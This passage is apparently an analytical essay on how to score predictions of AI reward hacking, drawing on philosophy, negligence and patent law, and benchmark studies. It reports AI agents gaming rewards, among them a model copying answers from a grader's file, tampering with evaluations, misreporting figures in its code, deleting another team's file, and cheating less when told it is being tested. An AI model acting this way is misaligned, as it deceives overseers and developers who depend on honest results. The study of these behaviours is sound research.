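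The other story is about a fair coin that you believe always has a lion on the tails side. You learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Tails has divided in two, just as "a tenant" did, but here tails should clearly stay at 50 percent, and only the lion should become less likely. Steele and Stefánsson proposed a weaker version of Bradley's rule that handles the singing tenant well. Applied to the coin, it would keep heads as likely as the lion and make tails more likely than heads, which is absurd. Mahtani doubts that any formal rule could give the right answer in both stories, because the probabilities are the same at the start.

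An earlier probability for a broad category of behavior means little as evidence of foresight unless the forecaster also recorded how they arrived at it. Suppose a designer puts a 10 percent chance on "the agent will exploit the simulator" and then learns of a kind of exploit that is new to them. If they reached 10 percent by adding up the exploits they could think of, the total should rise because it left this one out. If they based it on how often agents have exploited similar simulators, it should stay the same because that rate already includes kinds of exploits they hadn't thought of.

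Mahtani explains the difference between the stories by arguing that people can have attitudes toward possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised to discover another tenant, while an old friend who had often stayed in the same small apartment would be astonished, even though neither had thought of another tenant. By that reasoning, the hide-and-seek researchers' surprise at box surfing, and their lack of surprise at the first four stages, is some evidence of what they had expected. But surprise is no substitute for a written prediction, because people report it afterwards and can't act on an expectation they don't know they have.

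### Something I have not thought of

A careful list of possibilities might end with a catch-all such as "something I have not thought of". Expanding such a list is also a kind of refinement, because the catch-all already covers any new item. The short stories were covered by "some other kind of book", and the flowers by "some other way of earning the reward".

De Canson traces the idea to Abner Shimony, who proposed in 1970 that scientists leave the catch-all out of probability calculations and calculate probabilities only within a range of hypotheses local to each investigation. Wesley Salmon later wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. In the standard illustration, a physicist at the end of the nineteenth century can compare how well two classical theories fit the evidence, but has no way to judge the fit of a theory that nobody has formulated.

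De Canson replies that you can know a lot about a possibility without knowing what it is. If the person who gave you the book loves experimental literature, the book may well be neither a novel nor poetry, even if you can't name a third kind. A physicist who knows how many successful theories scientists have abandoned may reasonably expect that the true theory is one nobody has thought of yet. Many ordinary possibilities are also hard to assess. To someone without training in physics, "supersymmetry" may mean only "some other theory". De Canson concludes that the catch-all is not different in principle from other possibilities, and that all awareness growth is refinement, because it consists in learning to distinguish possibilities you used to lump together.

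Steele and Stefánsson are not convinced by a catch-all that contains every other way the world might be, because it seems to require grasping all possibilities, including those one cannot describe. They also want a theory that applies to people who do not suspect they have missed anything. But they accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever a particular person thinks they may have left out.

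The modest version is enough for judging predictions, and de Canson seems right that evidence can bear on it. A designer who has read about dozens of agents that found unexpected exploits has reason to assign a substantial probability to "an exploit I have not thought of". The philosophers in this dispute disagree about how to represent such a person, but none of them denies that such people exist.

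A possibility can affect a forecast before anyone has thought of it. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of regime change in a country from how often regimes have fallen in the past. A natural disaster then causes chaos, and the government falls. The forecaster never considered disasters, but if disasters caused some of the past collapses, the estimate already included that risk, although in practice it is often unclear how fully.

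A team that sets aside time for reward problems based on its past projects is planning sensibly, but it has a poor claim to foresight. A catch-all prediction that such problems will occur covers every behavior missing from the list, and nobody can derive a particular behavior from it. It also fails the probability standard, because a rate taken from past projects is the baseline that a prediction has to improve on. It does best on the action standard, because someone who takes it seriously will watch the agent play and keep the training run easy to stop, whatever the agent turns out to do.

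### How courts settled on a level of detail

Judges in negligence cases must decide how specifically a harm had to be foreseeable, because compensation depends on the answer. They ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. Two British cases from 1963 show that the answer can depend heavily on how one describes the harm.

One case began in Edinburgh, when Post Office workmen went for tea one evening and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, came to explore, and the younger one stumbled over a lamp and knocked it into the hole. Some of the paraffin vaporized and exploded, and a witness saw a flame about 30 feet high. The boy fell into the manhole and was badly burned. The experts agreed that no one would have expected such an explosion.

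The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 commentary in the Sydney Law Review, the Post Office's lawyer conceded on appeal that minor burns were foreseeable, but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything one would expect of a small naked light.

The House of Lords decided for the boy in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Lord Reid held that defendants escape liability only if the damage differs in kind from what was foreseeable, not if the injuries are just worse than anyone would have expected. The lamp was "a known source of danger", even though it exploded unpredictably. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion was too fine, because it would let a boy recover damages if he spilled the lamp and set his clothes alight, but not if the lamp exploded in his face.

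Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a case that looks similar, *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory hardened metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Someone accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos cement cover into the liquid. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and injured the people standing nearby, including a worker who had come with a message for the foreman. Later experiments showed that the cover material gives off water above 500 degrees, and that the water turns to steam. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years.

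The injured worker's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. He argued that everyone knew an object falling into the bath might splash hot liquid on a bystander, and that the eruption was only a more dramatic splash. The judges disagreed. Lord Pearce, who had also sat on *Hughes*, thought it unrealistic to treat the accident as a variant of splashing, because a chemical change beneath the surface had caused it. It was, in Lord Reid's phrase, "the intrusion of a new and unexpected factor".

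The boy and the factory worker were both burned. If it were enough that burns were foreseeable, the factory worker should have won, and the boy should have lost if the foreseeable harm had to be burns from exploding paraffin vapor. The judges chose descriptions of intermediate specificity, such as a burn from a lamp or a burn from a splash. These roughly match the exploit class on the four-step scale, where a prediction identifies a known danger and the sort of harm it does but leaves the mechanism open.

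The two cases are hard to distinguish. The vapor explosion was as unforeseeable as the chemistry of the cover, and the molten cyanide was surely as well known a danger as the lamp. The cases can be reconciled if the test is whether people had reason to fear the object that caused the harm, since anyone could see that a lamp might hurt a child and nobody suspected the cover. But a court that described the danger as "the hot liquid" might have decided for the worker.

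Negligence law is closer to coverage than to the other three standards, but it limits how broad the description may be. It also partly resembles the action standard, because defendants are liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. The action standard alone can't explain the results, however, because the company won even though more care with the cover would have prevented the eruption, just as a watchman would have kept the boys from the manhole.

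In the factory case, Lord Justice Diplock also explained why the description must not be too broad. The trial judge had reasoned that everyone knew some substances explode in such heat, so the company should have kept anything that could explode out of the bath. But the bath was meant for dipping things into. Under the trial judge's rule, any explosion would show that the object dipped could cause one, and the company would be liable however carefully it had chosen its materials. The argument "Some rewards can be gamed, so the designers should have prevented this" has the same flaw, because whatever an agent does to earn an unintended reward will show afterwards that the reward could be gamed in that way.

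Negligence law differs from the question about AI systems because judges ask what a reasonable person *would* have foreseen and don't need an earlier statement. Patent law is closer, because it starts from a dated document. An invention is not new if an earlier publication disclosed it or, in legal terms, "anticipated" it. In chemistry, the publication often describes a broad class of compounds (a genus), and a later applicant claims one member of it (a species). American courts hold that the genus anticipates the species only if a skilled reader would "at once envisage" that member.

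The leading case is *In re Petering*, which the US Court of Customs and Patent Appeals decided in 1962. An earlier patent gave a general formula covering a vast and perhaps infinite number of compounds. The court held that the formula alone did not anticipate the compound in dispute. But the patent also stated which variants its author preferred, and these preferences narrowed the class to about 20 compounds. The court found that a chemist reading the patent would envisage every one of them, including the one in dispute.

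The patent standard is derivability with a limit on how many possibilities the reader has to consider. "It may exploit the simulator" resembles the general formula, and nobody reading it would at once envisage a seeker riding a box. The noisy-TV warning is harder to judge because, applied to the game, it gives a list about as short as the one in *Petering*. But the warning doesn't mention the game, so the reader has to do the narrowing that was already done for the chemist in the patent. "At once" also allows less time than a designer planning a training run would have. The warning therefore probably did not anticipate the flowers by the patent standard, although a competent designer could have used it to find them.

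### The case for warning about a class

If only fully specific predictions counted, almost no specification gaming would count as foreseen. Defenders of broader warnings argue that people can often foresee only a class of behavior, and that doing so is still worth the effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, makes this case in *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment.

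Yudkowsky worries about AI systems that behave well until they reach some level of ability and then behave worse. In some of these cases, the system does not yet intend to change, so even someone who could read its thoughts at the earlier stage would find nothing wrong. Observation then gives no warning, and people have to work out in advance what might happen. Yudkowsky concedes that such problems can be hard to see and that analysts may miss one, but does not think this is a reason to stop looking. If even one of the predicted problems is real, a policy of building first and watching what happens will fail.

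The argument is strongest on the action standard, but its strength depends on how easily a mistake can be seen and fixed. Whidden could watch the agent stand among the flowers, study the spot and change one number, so a warning would have helped little. Where a mistake is hidden or can't be undone, a description of the class it belongs to may be all designers have before it is too late.

The Arbital entry also records objections. Critics might call the program too pessimistic, or say that it has no contact with reality and produces only bad ideas. A more specific complaint is that nobody has explicitly modeled many of the problems. For example, no one has described a level of ability at which our poor understanding of self-referential reasoning (a system's reasoning about itself) would lead to disaster. Such a description would clarify the problem and help show that it is serious. On the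 four-step scale, these critics are asking for a mechanism. The request is fair, but the noisy-TV case suggests that a warning can be useful before anyone has worked out the mechanism in a particular system.

The opposing view is that a warning compatible with every outcome deserves no credit, because it could never have turned out to be wrong. This is correct on the probability standard, but whether a warning raises the probability of a behavior above the baseline depends on what its readers already believed. The same warning can therefore be informative at one time but not at another. Yudkowsky points out that a foreseen difficulty matters most where other people appear to think there is none. "This score can be gamed" would have been news to the team that assumed the points in CoastRunners would reflect progress in the race, but most experienced developers today already expect a reward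 function to have loopholes and would learn nothing from it.

Developers who expect loopholes still get surprised. Dharna and colleagues write that AI algorithms frequently surprise even the experts who build them. Steele and Stefánsson write that people can learn to recognize situations in which something they have not thought of is likely to turn up, but can never predict what it will be. In the same way, a developer can expect a loophole without knowing how it will work. To get credit for foreseeing more than that, the developer has to write down something from which a colleague who knows the design but not the result could produce a short list that includes what the system goes on to do.

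## Scoring a prediction made at a given level of detail

A list of possible exploits is easier to judge once its author has given each entry a probability. Probabilities at different levels of detail have to agree with each other. Every mechanism belongs to an exploit class, so

*P(mechanism) = P(class) × the mechanism's share within the class*

The share is the probability of the specific mechanism, given that something in its class occurs. If a designer sees a 40 percent chance that an agent will collect some repeatable reward, and thinks half of those cases would involve reappearing targets, the designer should give reappearing targets a 20 percent chance. A share can't exceed 1, so a mechanism is never more probable than its class. Broad predictions therefore come true at least as often as the narrower ones they include, so ranking forecasters by how often they are right favors those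 who make the broadest predictions.

Surprisal is a better measure. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened, measured in bits. An outcome given a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one given a quarter has 2 bits, and one given a thousandth has about 10. Lower surprisal is better, and an outcome that the forecaster had ruled out has infinite surprisal.

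Logarithms turn the product above into a sum, so the surprisal of a mechanism is the surprisal of its class plus the surprisal of its share. For the designer, the surprisal of reappearing targets would have been 2.3 bits, with 1.3 from the class and 1 from the share. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025), a paper on statistical prediction, requires this of scoring rules: a detailed forecast should get the same score whether it is evaluated all at once or in stages from coarse to fine. Otherwise a comparison of forecasters would depend on how the outcomes were grouped.

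Surprisal also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. The logarithmic score is what *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) calls strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score only if they report the probability they believe. Some natural-looking rules lack this property, such as a score of 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Under this rule, someone who believes the event is 70 percent likely can expect 0.58 for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty.

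### Two designers and two hundred glitches

Suppose two designers are about to train an agent in a simulator that could contain 200 glitches, and that the agent will exploit at most one of them. Designer A gives "exploits a simulator glitch" a probability of 0.5 and has no idea which one, so each glitch gets 0.0025. Designer B also gives that prediction 0.5, but names ten glitches and spreads 0.2 evenly over them, leaving 0.3 for the other 190.

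| What the agent does | Surprisal for A | Surprisal for B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits no simulator bug | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |
| Exploits some simulator bug, scored only as a class | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |
| Exploits one of the ten named glitches | 8.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Exploits one of the other 190 | 8.6 bits | 9.3 bits |

Scoring only the class gives A and B the same result. B's 5.6 bits also shouldn't be compared with A's 1 bit for the class, because B's figure is for a much harder question. Both have to be scored on the same question. A gave no probabilities for individual glitches, so the scorer has to assign them, here by spreading A's probability for the class evenly across the glitches.

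B scores 3 bits better than A when the exploited glitch is on B's list and about 0.66 bits worse when it isn't. If *q* is the fraction of exploited glitches that are on the list, B scores better on average only when 3*q* is greater than 0.66(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 18 percent. Ten glitches drawn at random would account for 5 percent of exploits, and B would then score about half a bit worse per exploit than A, who named none. If B's ten account for 40 percent, as B's probabilities imply, B scores 0.8 bits better per exploit.

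Naming specific outcomes earns credit only if the forecaster picks them better than chance, and how much better depends on how much probability the forecaster puts on them. A more cautious designer who put a tenth of the class's probability on the same ten glitches would break even at a hit rate of about 7 percent, but would gain only 1 bit from each hit.

The weak point of this arithmetic is the number 200. Real simulators have no complete list of glitches, and the chance level depends on how finely someone divides the unnamed ones. If the 190 others were 1,900, A's even spread would be much thinner, and B would break even at 10 percent without having learned anything. Forecasters who want to be compared should agree on the list of alternatives before the run.

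The way a forecaster divides a class also determines how well the class predicts evidence. The likelihood of a class, meaning the probability of some piece of evidence if the class is true, is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their shares. Suppose an agent turns up outside the arena walls, and each of B's ten glitches would produce this with probability 0.9, while each of the others would with probability 0.01. The probability of this evidence given "a simulator bug" is then 0.37 for B but only 0.05 for A. These differ by a factor of almost seven, even though the two designers use the same words. Because the likelihood of a class is an average, it can't exceed the highest likelihood among the mechanisms in it.

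### Naming the loophole before training

Such predictions can beat chance, at least under controlled conditions. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on math problems, with a second language model as the judge deciding the reward. Some such judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers studied 14 patterns of this kind and tried to predict which one the model would exploit first.

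The predictor, exposure, is the product of how often the untrained model produces a pattern, how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and the number of answers per training step. A pattern that the judge always accepts is harmless if the model never tries it. In all 12 main runs in which the model exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone correctly predicted the first one exploited in only six of those runs.

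An even spread over 14 patterns gives a surprisal of 3.8 bits per run, so a forecast could improve on it considerably. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs. In four of them a rule blocked one pattern, and they named the winning pattern in three. A forecaster who had claimed certainty each time would have an infinite surprisal from the run they got wrong. One who had given each named pattern 90 percent, with the rest spread evenly, would average 1.8 bits, against 3.7 for an even spread over the 13 remaining patterns. In the other six runs their predictions were all correct, but only two patterns had a serious chance of winning, so guessing by coin flip would get all six right one time in 64.

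The team made the task easier in one respect by first teaching the model to produce these patterns occasionally, because the untrained model hardly ever did (19 times in 174,760 answers). Without that step, the model exploited nothing within 300 training steps. The predictions also concern only the first loophole. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the initial winner by the end, so timing is also part of the question.

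### Why a warning that fits every system tells no two apart

Measured rates show how much variation is hidden behind "it may game the reward", a warning that fits nearly every system.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, that could be done honestly or through shortcuts. One job was to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 did it in two steps by listing the directory, finding an index file that belonged to the grader, and copying the answers. The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as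 R1-Zero but went through much less reinforcement learning. A warning that models may take such shortcuts fits both DeepSeek models, even though R1-Zero took them about 23 times as often as V3.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the spread is even wider among current ones. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives rates at the high end, with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

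Surprisal measures how much knowing these rates improves a forecast. For equal numbers of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a forecaster who knows only that agents sometimes cheat, and by luck uses the correct average of 31.8 percent for both, has an average surprisal of 0.90 bits per run. A forecaster who knows each model's own rate averages 0.51 bits. The improvement of 0.39 bits per run comes from knowing how the two models differ, which a general warning that agents sometimes cheat doesn't include.

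The rates are imprecise. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate is 4.1 percent. Small differences between neighboring rates therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be noise.

Combining one system's rate with a share taken from many systems is also risky. Across all of Thaman's models, 31 percent of the exploits consisted of skipping required steps or faking their results. Applying that share to o3's overall rate of 11.8 percent would give 3.7 percent, but the share is probably wrong for o3, whose most common exploit was tampering with the evaluation.

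### A rate needs its conditions

Thaman also made a harder version of each task, with more data, decoys and tighter limits but the same available shortcuts. The two Claude models that had never cheated on the original tasks cheated in 1.8 and 1.2 percent of these runs, and R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent. A forecaster who had treated the observed zero as a probability of zero would have received an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring. The 95 percent interval around those zeros already reached 1.3 percent. Stricter checks and restricted file access cut the average cheating rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent.

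Much smaller changes can matter as much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes adding one sentence to the start of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The sentence stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was one environment and a few days' work, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, the forecast "Fable 5.2 will cheat on this task about a third of the time" would have been accurate for the original task but far too high once the sentence was added.

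An agent's behavior can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent did. A forecaster who predicted 33 percent for this second group would be penalized 1.6 bits for each agent that cheated, compared with 0.09 bits for a forecast of 94 percent.

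A prediction about a broad category of behavior can be informative if it includes a number and a setting. For example, "Agents that have seen an accepted cheat will cheat more than 80 percent of the time" is informative because it could easily have been false, even though it doesn't specify an exploit.

### Predicting when: SimHack

A prediction can also be made more specific by saying when the behavior will appear. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) set out to predict, before a training run begins, the step at which reward hacking takes over. They define this step as the first at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks.

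The training uses programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and has two deliberate loopholes. In the first, the prompt states that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't include the function. The model can write its own version, which the loophole check then runs. In the second, the instruction is to write the most minimal code that passes the examples shown, so the model can put the expected answers directly in its code. In both cases, a program gets full reward if it solves the problem or passes the loophole check. A detector labels every attempt *hack*, *correct* or *other*.

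Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often at the start does not necessarily reach onset sooner. With the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem shifted the onset considerably, and repeated runs of the same training plan also differed. Lyu and colleagues found that high exposure goes with early exploitation, but they kept most of the training plan fixed. When they switched to easy problems, no pattern of exploitation increased sharply.

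SimHack is a small simulator that stands in for the training run. For each programming problem it keeps three probabilities, one per label, which it first estimates by sampling the untrained model many times. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It selects the problems that the training plan would use at this step.
2. It draws a set of attempts at random from the current probabilities.
3. It adjusts the probabilities for all problems, because a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

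The simulator learns the size of these adjustments from a few real runs. Running it many times for a new plan gives a range of onset steps, without training the model under that plan.

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted the onset for eight training plans on a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean that SimHack ordered the eight plans perfectly. For comparison, they also estimated each plan's onset from five real runs of that plan. This did worse, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67. Five runs are evidently too few to estimate an onset that varies so much between repeats.

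Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight plans, which uses a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues count a run that never reaches the threshold as having its onset at the last step, so hacking probably never took over in this plan, either in the simulation or in reality. Without this plan, the average error is 12.9 percent. SimHack also had less of an advantage in predicting early onsets. A cautious designer might care most about the step by which a fifth of runs had gone bad. For that step, SimHack's average loss was 7.9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the five real runs, and it did worse than they did on three of the eight plans.

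The predictions were good enough to act on. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems and trained models on them. Hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings. The ten small runs behind the simulator used about 133 GPU hours, and one run of the larger model uses about 49, so the method starts to save compute at around three plans, not counting the initial sampling.

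SimHack covers only part of the problem of foresight, though. Deng and colleagues already knew the loophole when they made their predictions, because they had built it, and they had a detector that recognized it. The new plans drew on the same pool of problems as the old ones. The remaining question was when hacking would take over. If the model had discovered some third way to earn the reward, the detector would probably have labeled it *other*, and the simulator would not have predicted it. The three labels also hide changes within a class. In the second environment, for example, programs that passed only the visible examples were often honest mistakes at first and rarely outright hardcoding, but hardcoding came to dominate.

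A forecast made partway through a training run can use information that the model's behavior doesn't show. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a score, measured by probing a model during training, that rises before hacking becomes frequent. Models that hacked less than 5 percent of the time but had a high score were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25 percent for models that started at 15 to 30 percent but had a low score. A forecaster who extrapolated from current behavior would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

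### Writing a prediction that can be scored

A prediction needs five things before anyone can score it:

- *Environment:* the system, the task, the reward, and any condition known to matter, such as what the prompt reveals about testing.
- *Level:* whether the prediction concerns an exploit class, a mechanism or an instance, with the list of alternatives at that level.
- *Probability:* a number for each listed alternative and for "something else", adding up to 1.
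- *Deadline:* the training step or date by which the behavior has to appear.
- *Hit:* what an observer must see, how often, and who decides.

The last of these takes the most care because researchers use different definitions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan's definition is broader, and according to Faisal, one of its examples is an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file another team was still using. Deng and colleagues count a correct program as a hack if it comes with a rigged test function. The same run could therefore be a hit under one definition and a miss under another.

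Detectors make mistakes too. AISI uses a language model to search for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automatic classifier had flagged and found three false alarms. The blogger peralice mistook several flagged runs by Fable 5.2 for grader errors before finding that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A forecaster should decide beforehand whether the detector's result is final or a person will review it.

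Before OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, someone could have written this forecast: "With the game's score as the reward, there is a 30 percent chance that by the end of training the agent will earn most of its points by collecting the same rewards repeatedly instead of finishing the course. There is a 20 percent chance that it will do so by circling a group of reappearing targets. Either prediction counts as a hit if two people who watch 100 recorded races see the behavior in at least half of them." Given what the boat actually did, the forecaster's penalty would have been 1.7 bits for the first prediction, which names a class of behavior, and 2.3 bits for the second, which names the mechanism. If the boat had raced properly, the penalty for the first would have been half a bit. The forecaster would not have needed to predict that the boat would circle three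 targets in a lagoon, and would have needed to know only that targets in the game reappear.

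## Turning a broad category into specific candidate goals

A forecaster can assign a probability to reappearing targets only after thinking of them. A warning such as "it may game the reward" is at best a reason to search the system's design for something specific.

One way to search takes four steps:

1. *List the parts.* Write down every reward term, every sensor, every rule of the physics or the game, and every program or person that grades the result.
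2. *Cross them with the exploit classes.* For each part and each class on a list drawn from past cases, ask how the system could exploit this part in that way.
3. *Write a sentence.* It has to name the part and say what the system would do. If nothing comes to mind, leave the cell empty.
4. *State a goal.* Say what a system would have to be pursuing to behave like that.

The last step turns a list of behaviors into goal hypotheses, which also predict what the system will do in other situations.

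### A grid for one small environment

Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge found two exploits. They collected more reward by letting Protoss enemies' shields recover and damaging them again, and they left the control area so that StarCraft's built-in AI fought for them.

Five parts of the setup matter here: the reward for damaging enemies, the rule that shields recover, the edge of the control area, what each unit can see, and the reward curve by which the researchers judged progress. The benchmark dates from 2019, so a fair list of exploit classes should rely only on earlier cases. Four classes meet that condition:

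- *Repeatable rewards*, as with the boat in the lagoon (2016).
- *Faulty or unrealistic rules*, as with the simulator bugs that evolving programs exploited (collected in 2018).
- *Misled judges*, as with the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object (2017).
- *Borrowed work*, where something else does the job, as with an evolved radio (2002).

Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without the capacitors that normally set its frequency. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate steadily. Instead, it used the tracks of its circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby PCs.

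Five parts and four classes make 20 cells. Nine of them suggest something:

| Part | Exploit class | What the agents would do | A goal that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for damage | Repeatable reward | Wound the same enemy again and again without killing it | Deal as much damage as possible |
| Reward for damage | Faulty rule | Collect reward for harm that enemies do to one another | Have enemies lose health, whatever the cause |
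| Reward for damage | Borrowed work | Hide while teammates fight, if the team shares its reward | Stay alive while the reward comes in |
| Recovering shields | Repeatable reward | Strip a Protoss shield, wait for it to recover, and strip it again | Keep a damaged enemy alive as a source of reward |
| Edge of the control area | Repeatable reward | Cross the edge and return, if crossing restores the enemy's health | Restart the battle |
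| Edge of the control area | Faulty rule | Fight from a spot on the edge that enemies cannot reach | Avoid being hit |
| Edge of the control area | Borrowed work | Leave the area so that the built-in AI takes over | Win, no matter who does the fighting |
| What each unit sees | Faulty rule | Aim at enemies that a human player could not see | Win with any information the program supplies |
| Reward curve | Misled judge | Push the reward up without fighting any better | Raise the number |

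The first and fourth rows describe the same behavior at different levels of detail, and the last row only repeats "games the reward". That leaves seven specific behaviors, including the two that occurred. (The early experiments in which units left the area did not use the reward for damage, so a careful designer would have filled in a separate grid for each version.)

The two hits are not evidence that the grid would have worked in 2019, because anyone who fills it in today knows both answers. The class "borrowed work" is especially suspect. The radio was a published example, but few people would have thought to turn it into a class before seeing StarCraft agents do something similar. To test the grid properly, people would need to fill it in for environments whose results they have not seen.

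A behavior usually fits more than one goal. For example, units that run out of the control area may be trying to win by any means, get away from the enemy, or just reach the edge. Seven behaviors with two or three possible goals each give 14 to 21 hypotheses, few enough for a team to test.

Larger environments have more cells, but the number stays manageable as long as each exploit uses one part. Twenty parts and eight classes make 160 cells, which a team could go through in a day or two. But box surfing depended on at least three parts: the movement force, the grip and a locked ramp. Twenty parts form 1,140 groups of three, and crossing those with eight classes gives 9,120 cells. That is too many to fill in by hand, so even a diligent team could easily have missed box surfing.

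A grid can also lack a row. Designers who forgot that StarCraft's own AI takes over outside the control area would not have listed the edge as a part. Their grid would have had 16 cells instead of 20, with no sign that a row was missing.

### Missing branches

People are bad at noticing such gaps. The classic evidence is *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems".

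The three researchers describe the experiment again in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many delays each branch caused. One group of 93 students saw the whole tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three branches missing and a note that the branches shown probably did not cover every possibility. If these students had allowed for what was missing, "all other problems" would have received its usual share plus the shares of the missing branches. The researchers also repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

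| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches missing | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

On the full tree, students assigned 7.8 percent to "all other problems." The first shortened tree left out branches that had received 39 percentage points, but "all other problems" gained only about 6. Most of the rest went to the branches that remained, raising the battery's share from 26 to 43 percent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

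Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but in their data the mechanics did somewhat better. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16 percent. The groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree), so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the mechanics gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had, even though they dealt with the subject every working day.

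Fischhoff and colleagues also found the reverse effect. When they split one branch into two, people judged the problem it described to be more important, although the tree still covered the same failures.

Splitting affects choices as well as estimates. Guhling and Römeis (2026) ran a preregistered online experiment in which people chose between gambles for real money. When the researchers split an event in which one gamble paid better into two lines of the display, the share of people choosing that gamble rose by about 19.5 percentage points. Each further split added less than the one before. Moving the pieces to the right of the display weakened the effect by about 9 points.

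### Why "all other" gets too little

There are several possible reasons why people neglect the last branch, and they call for different remedies. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three:

- *Availability:* people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and causes that are not on the page don't come to mind.
- *Ambiguity:* people do think of the missing causes but file them under a branch that is still there, for instance by counting a starter problem as a battery problem.
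- *Credibility:* people assume that whoever drew the tree would have shown anything important, so whatever remains must be minor.

The researchers varied how believable the story behind the fault tree was, and separately observed which causes people could produce and how they sorted them. Availability was the main problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the neglect, even though people had definite ideas of what a credible fault tree looks like.

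This matters to designers because telling them that a list is incomplete would mainly address credibility, and a note saying so did not help the students much. If the trouble is that missing causes don't come to mind, the remedy is to produce more causes.

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a general account of such effects. In this theory people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which reflects how much evidence for it a person can call to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

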